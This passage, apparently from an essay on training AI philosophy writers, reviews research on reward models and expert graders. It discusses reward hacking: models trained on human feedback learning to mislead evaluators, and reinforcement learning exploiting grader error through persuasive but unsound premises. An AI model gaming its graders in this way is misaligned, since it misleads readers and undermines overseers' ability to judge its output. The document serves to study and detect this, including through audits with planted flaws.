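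When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. Without the full stories, the newer model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn but can't fully explain the decline in accuracy, although their summary attributes the exploitation entirely to it. They repeated only one version of the story experiment and didn't rerun the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original study is still a useful warning, but it is poor evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

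The fault they found would be hard to avoid in philosophy. A grader of an essay on free will can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because both are in the essay. But there is no equivalent of the missing story, where a grader could look up whether the crucial premise is true. Philosophers are better informed than that reward model was, but they can't look it up either. Unsound gains in grades may therefore come more easily from attractive premises than from invalid inferences, which is another reason for auditors to rate premises and inferences separately.

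### Experienced debaters and informed audiences

Current models are persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with either a person or a model, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. On average, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

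The debaters competed against the models and were not their audience, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can persuade a champion debater to accept a bad argument. It also measured changes of opinion, not whether the arguments justified those changes.

The models' replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write messages about as long as the debaters' and just as slowly, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers conclude that the models win by supplying more information faster. An essay can also contain more claims than a reader can check in ten minutes, so auditors should compare essays of similar length and have enough time to examine each step.

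The models' lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among people who knew relatively little. Knowing about a policy also isn't the same as being trained to analyse arguments. We therefore can't safely assume either that philosophers are immune to persuasive writing or that they're as easy to persuade as the public.

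### What law professors preferred

Evidence about how experts judge models' answers is better in law than in philosophy. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors from 14 American law schools wrote questions that students might ask about contract law. The professors and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered 40 of them. The professors made 2,918 blind comparisons between answers, never judging their own. In comparisons between a professor's answer and a model's, they chose the model's 75% of the time, and every professor preferred the models' answers overall.

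This preference doesn't show that the models' reasoning was sound. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and that choice may depend on clarity, completeness or tone as well as on the argument. The human answers were also far from the professors' best, because the researchers had asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to do no research. With more time, the professors might have won more often.

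The models' answers may have won because they were better, not because they fooled the professors. The professors marked only 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. Salinas and colleagues also measured features such as length, structure and confidence of tone. Longer answers won more often, but these features together explained only part of the models' lead.

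The researchers take agreement among the judges as a sign that the judges applied a shared professional standard. Professors who saw the same pair agreed about 77% of the time on questions of legal policy, which often have no single right answer, and about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases. Two people who each independently chose the model's answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs. Agreement was clearly above this level on policy questions but only slightly above it on hypothetical cases. Even strong agreement could come from a shared weakness rather than a shared standard, and the same is true of agreement among graders in an ensemble.

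Professors whose own answers did well were about as likely to prefer the models' answers as those whose answers did badly. If the models' answers did contain persuasive mistakes, the professors who did well were apparently no better at noticing them. A more direct test would be to add a known mistake to some of the models' answers and check whether the professors still chose them.

The same test would work in philosophy. The developer could add essays with planted flaws, and matched essays without them, to the ones philosophers read in an audit. This would show how many flaws the auditors miss and allow a correction:

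estimated share of flawed essays = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If auditors catch 70% of the planted flaws, raise false alarms about 10% of the matched essays and report serious flaws in 35% of the trained writer's essays, the estimated share of the writer's essays with serious flaws is (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.70 − 0.10), or about 42%. The true figure may be higher, because if training has selected for flaws that are hard to see, the auditors will miss more of those than of the planted ones.

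### Rewarding philosophers' approval

Using expert philosophers' approval as the reward would train the writer to persuade philosophers, even if they are the best judges of arguments. An expert's rating, like a model's, is the sum of real quality and error, *s = q + e*, and reinforcement learning can raise the rating by increasing either one. Experts probably make fewer errors than current model graders, so the writer might improve more before it began to exploit those errors. But once it did, expert ratings might no longer work as a gold standard, and the developer would have no better judge to reveal the problem.

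Supporters of audits can reply that the experts' ratings don't need to enter the reward. In a training run of 1,000 steps with 256 essays each, the grader supplies 256,000 scores, while an audit of 194 pairs involves only 388 essays. If the philosophers' ratings are used only to assess the writer after training, their mistakes can't affect what it learns.

It is hard to keep audits completely separate from development. A developer who gets a bad result will want to change the grader, train again and hold another audit. If this continues until a model passes, the developer has selected for essays that these philosophers accept, much as repeatedly using a held-out judge to choose between checkpoints makes its scores less reliable. This selection is far weaker than in training, because the philosophers influence only a few decisions, but a final audit should still use readers who took no part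 in the earlier ones.

Expert ratings can also enter the reward indirectly. For example, a writing model trained against the judge model that learned from Cooper and colleagues' expert ratings would learn to satisfy a model of the experts' opinions. The developer can have some philosophers supply the training ratings and others do the audit. This protects the audit from the first group's individual quirks, but not from mistakes that both groups make. Choosing auditors from a different philosophical tradition would make shared mistakes less likely.

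A developer could also train directly against persuasiveness, by penalising the writer whenever experts approve an argument that someone can prove wrong. Finding enough of these arguments is difficult, because a developer can prove that an inference is invalid or that a mathematical claim is false, but can rarely disprove a disputed premise in ethics. The writer might learn to avoid misleading people about things they can check while continuing to mislead them about everything else.

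### The AI Philosophy Competition

The AI Philosophy Competition, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, will provide some evidence of how philosophers judge essays by current models. Each entrant may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. The essays must be mainly the work of AI, and entrants must explain how they produced them. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The competition is open until 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

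The winning essays may show how good AI-written philosophy can be with some human guidance, but the prize doesn't serve as an audit because the judges will know that the essays are mainly AI-generated and won't be comparing a trained writer with its starting model. Entrants may also generate many essays and submit only the best, in which case the winners would be poor evidence of the quality of a typical essay.

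The entrants' reports could still help researchers who study overfitting. Some entrants will probably use a model grader to choose from hundreds of drafts, and Zhou's experiment with computer programs showed that such selection can raise the grader's scores without improving the results. If the judges published their marks for all the entries, researchers could compare those marks with the graders' scores and look for essays that the graders scored highly but the philosophers rejected. The winning essays alone wouldn't be enough for this comparison, because philosophers will have approved of all of them.
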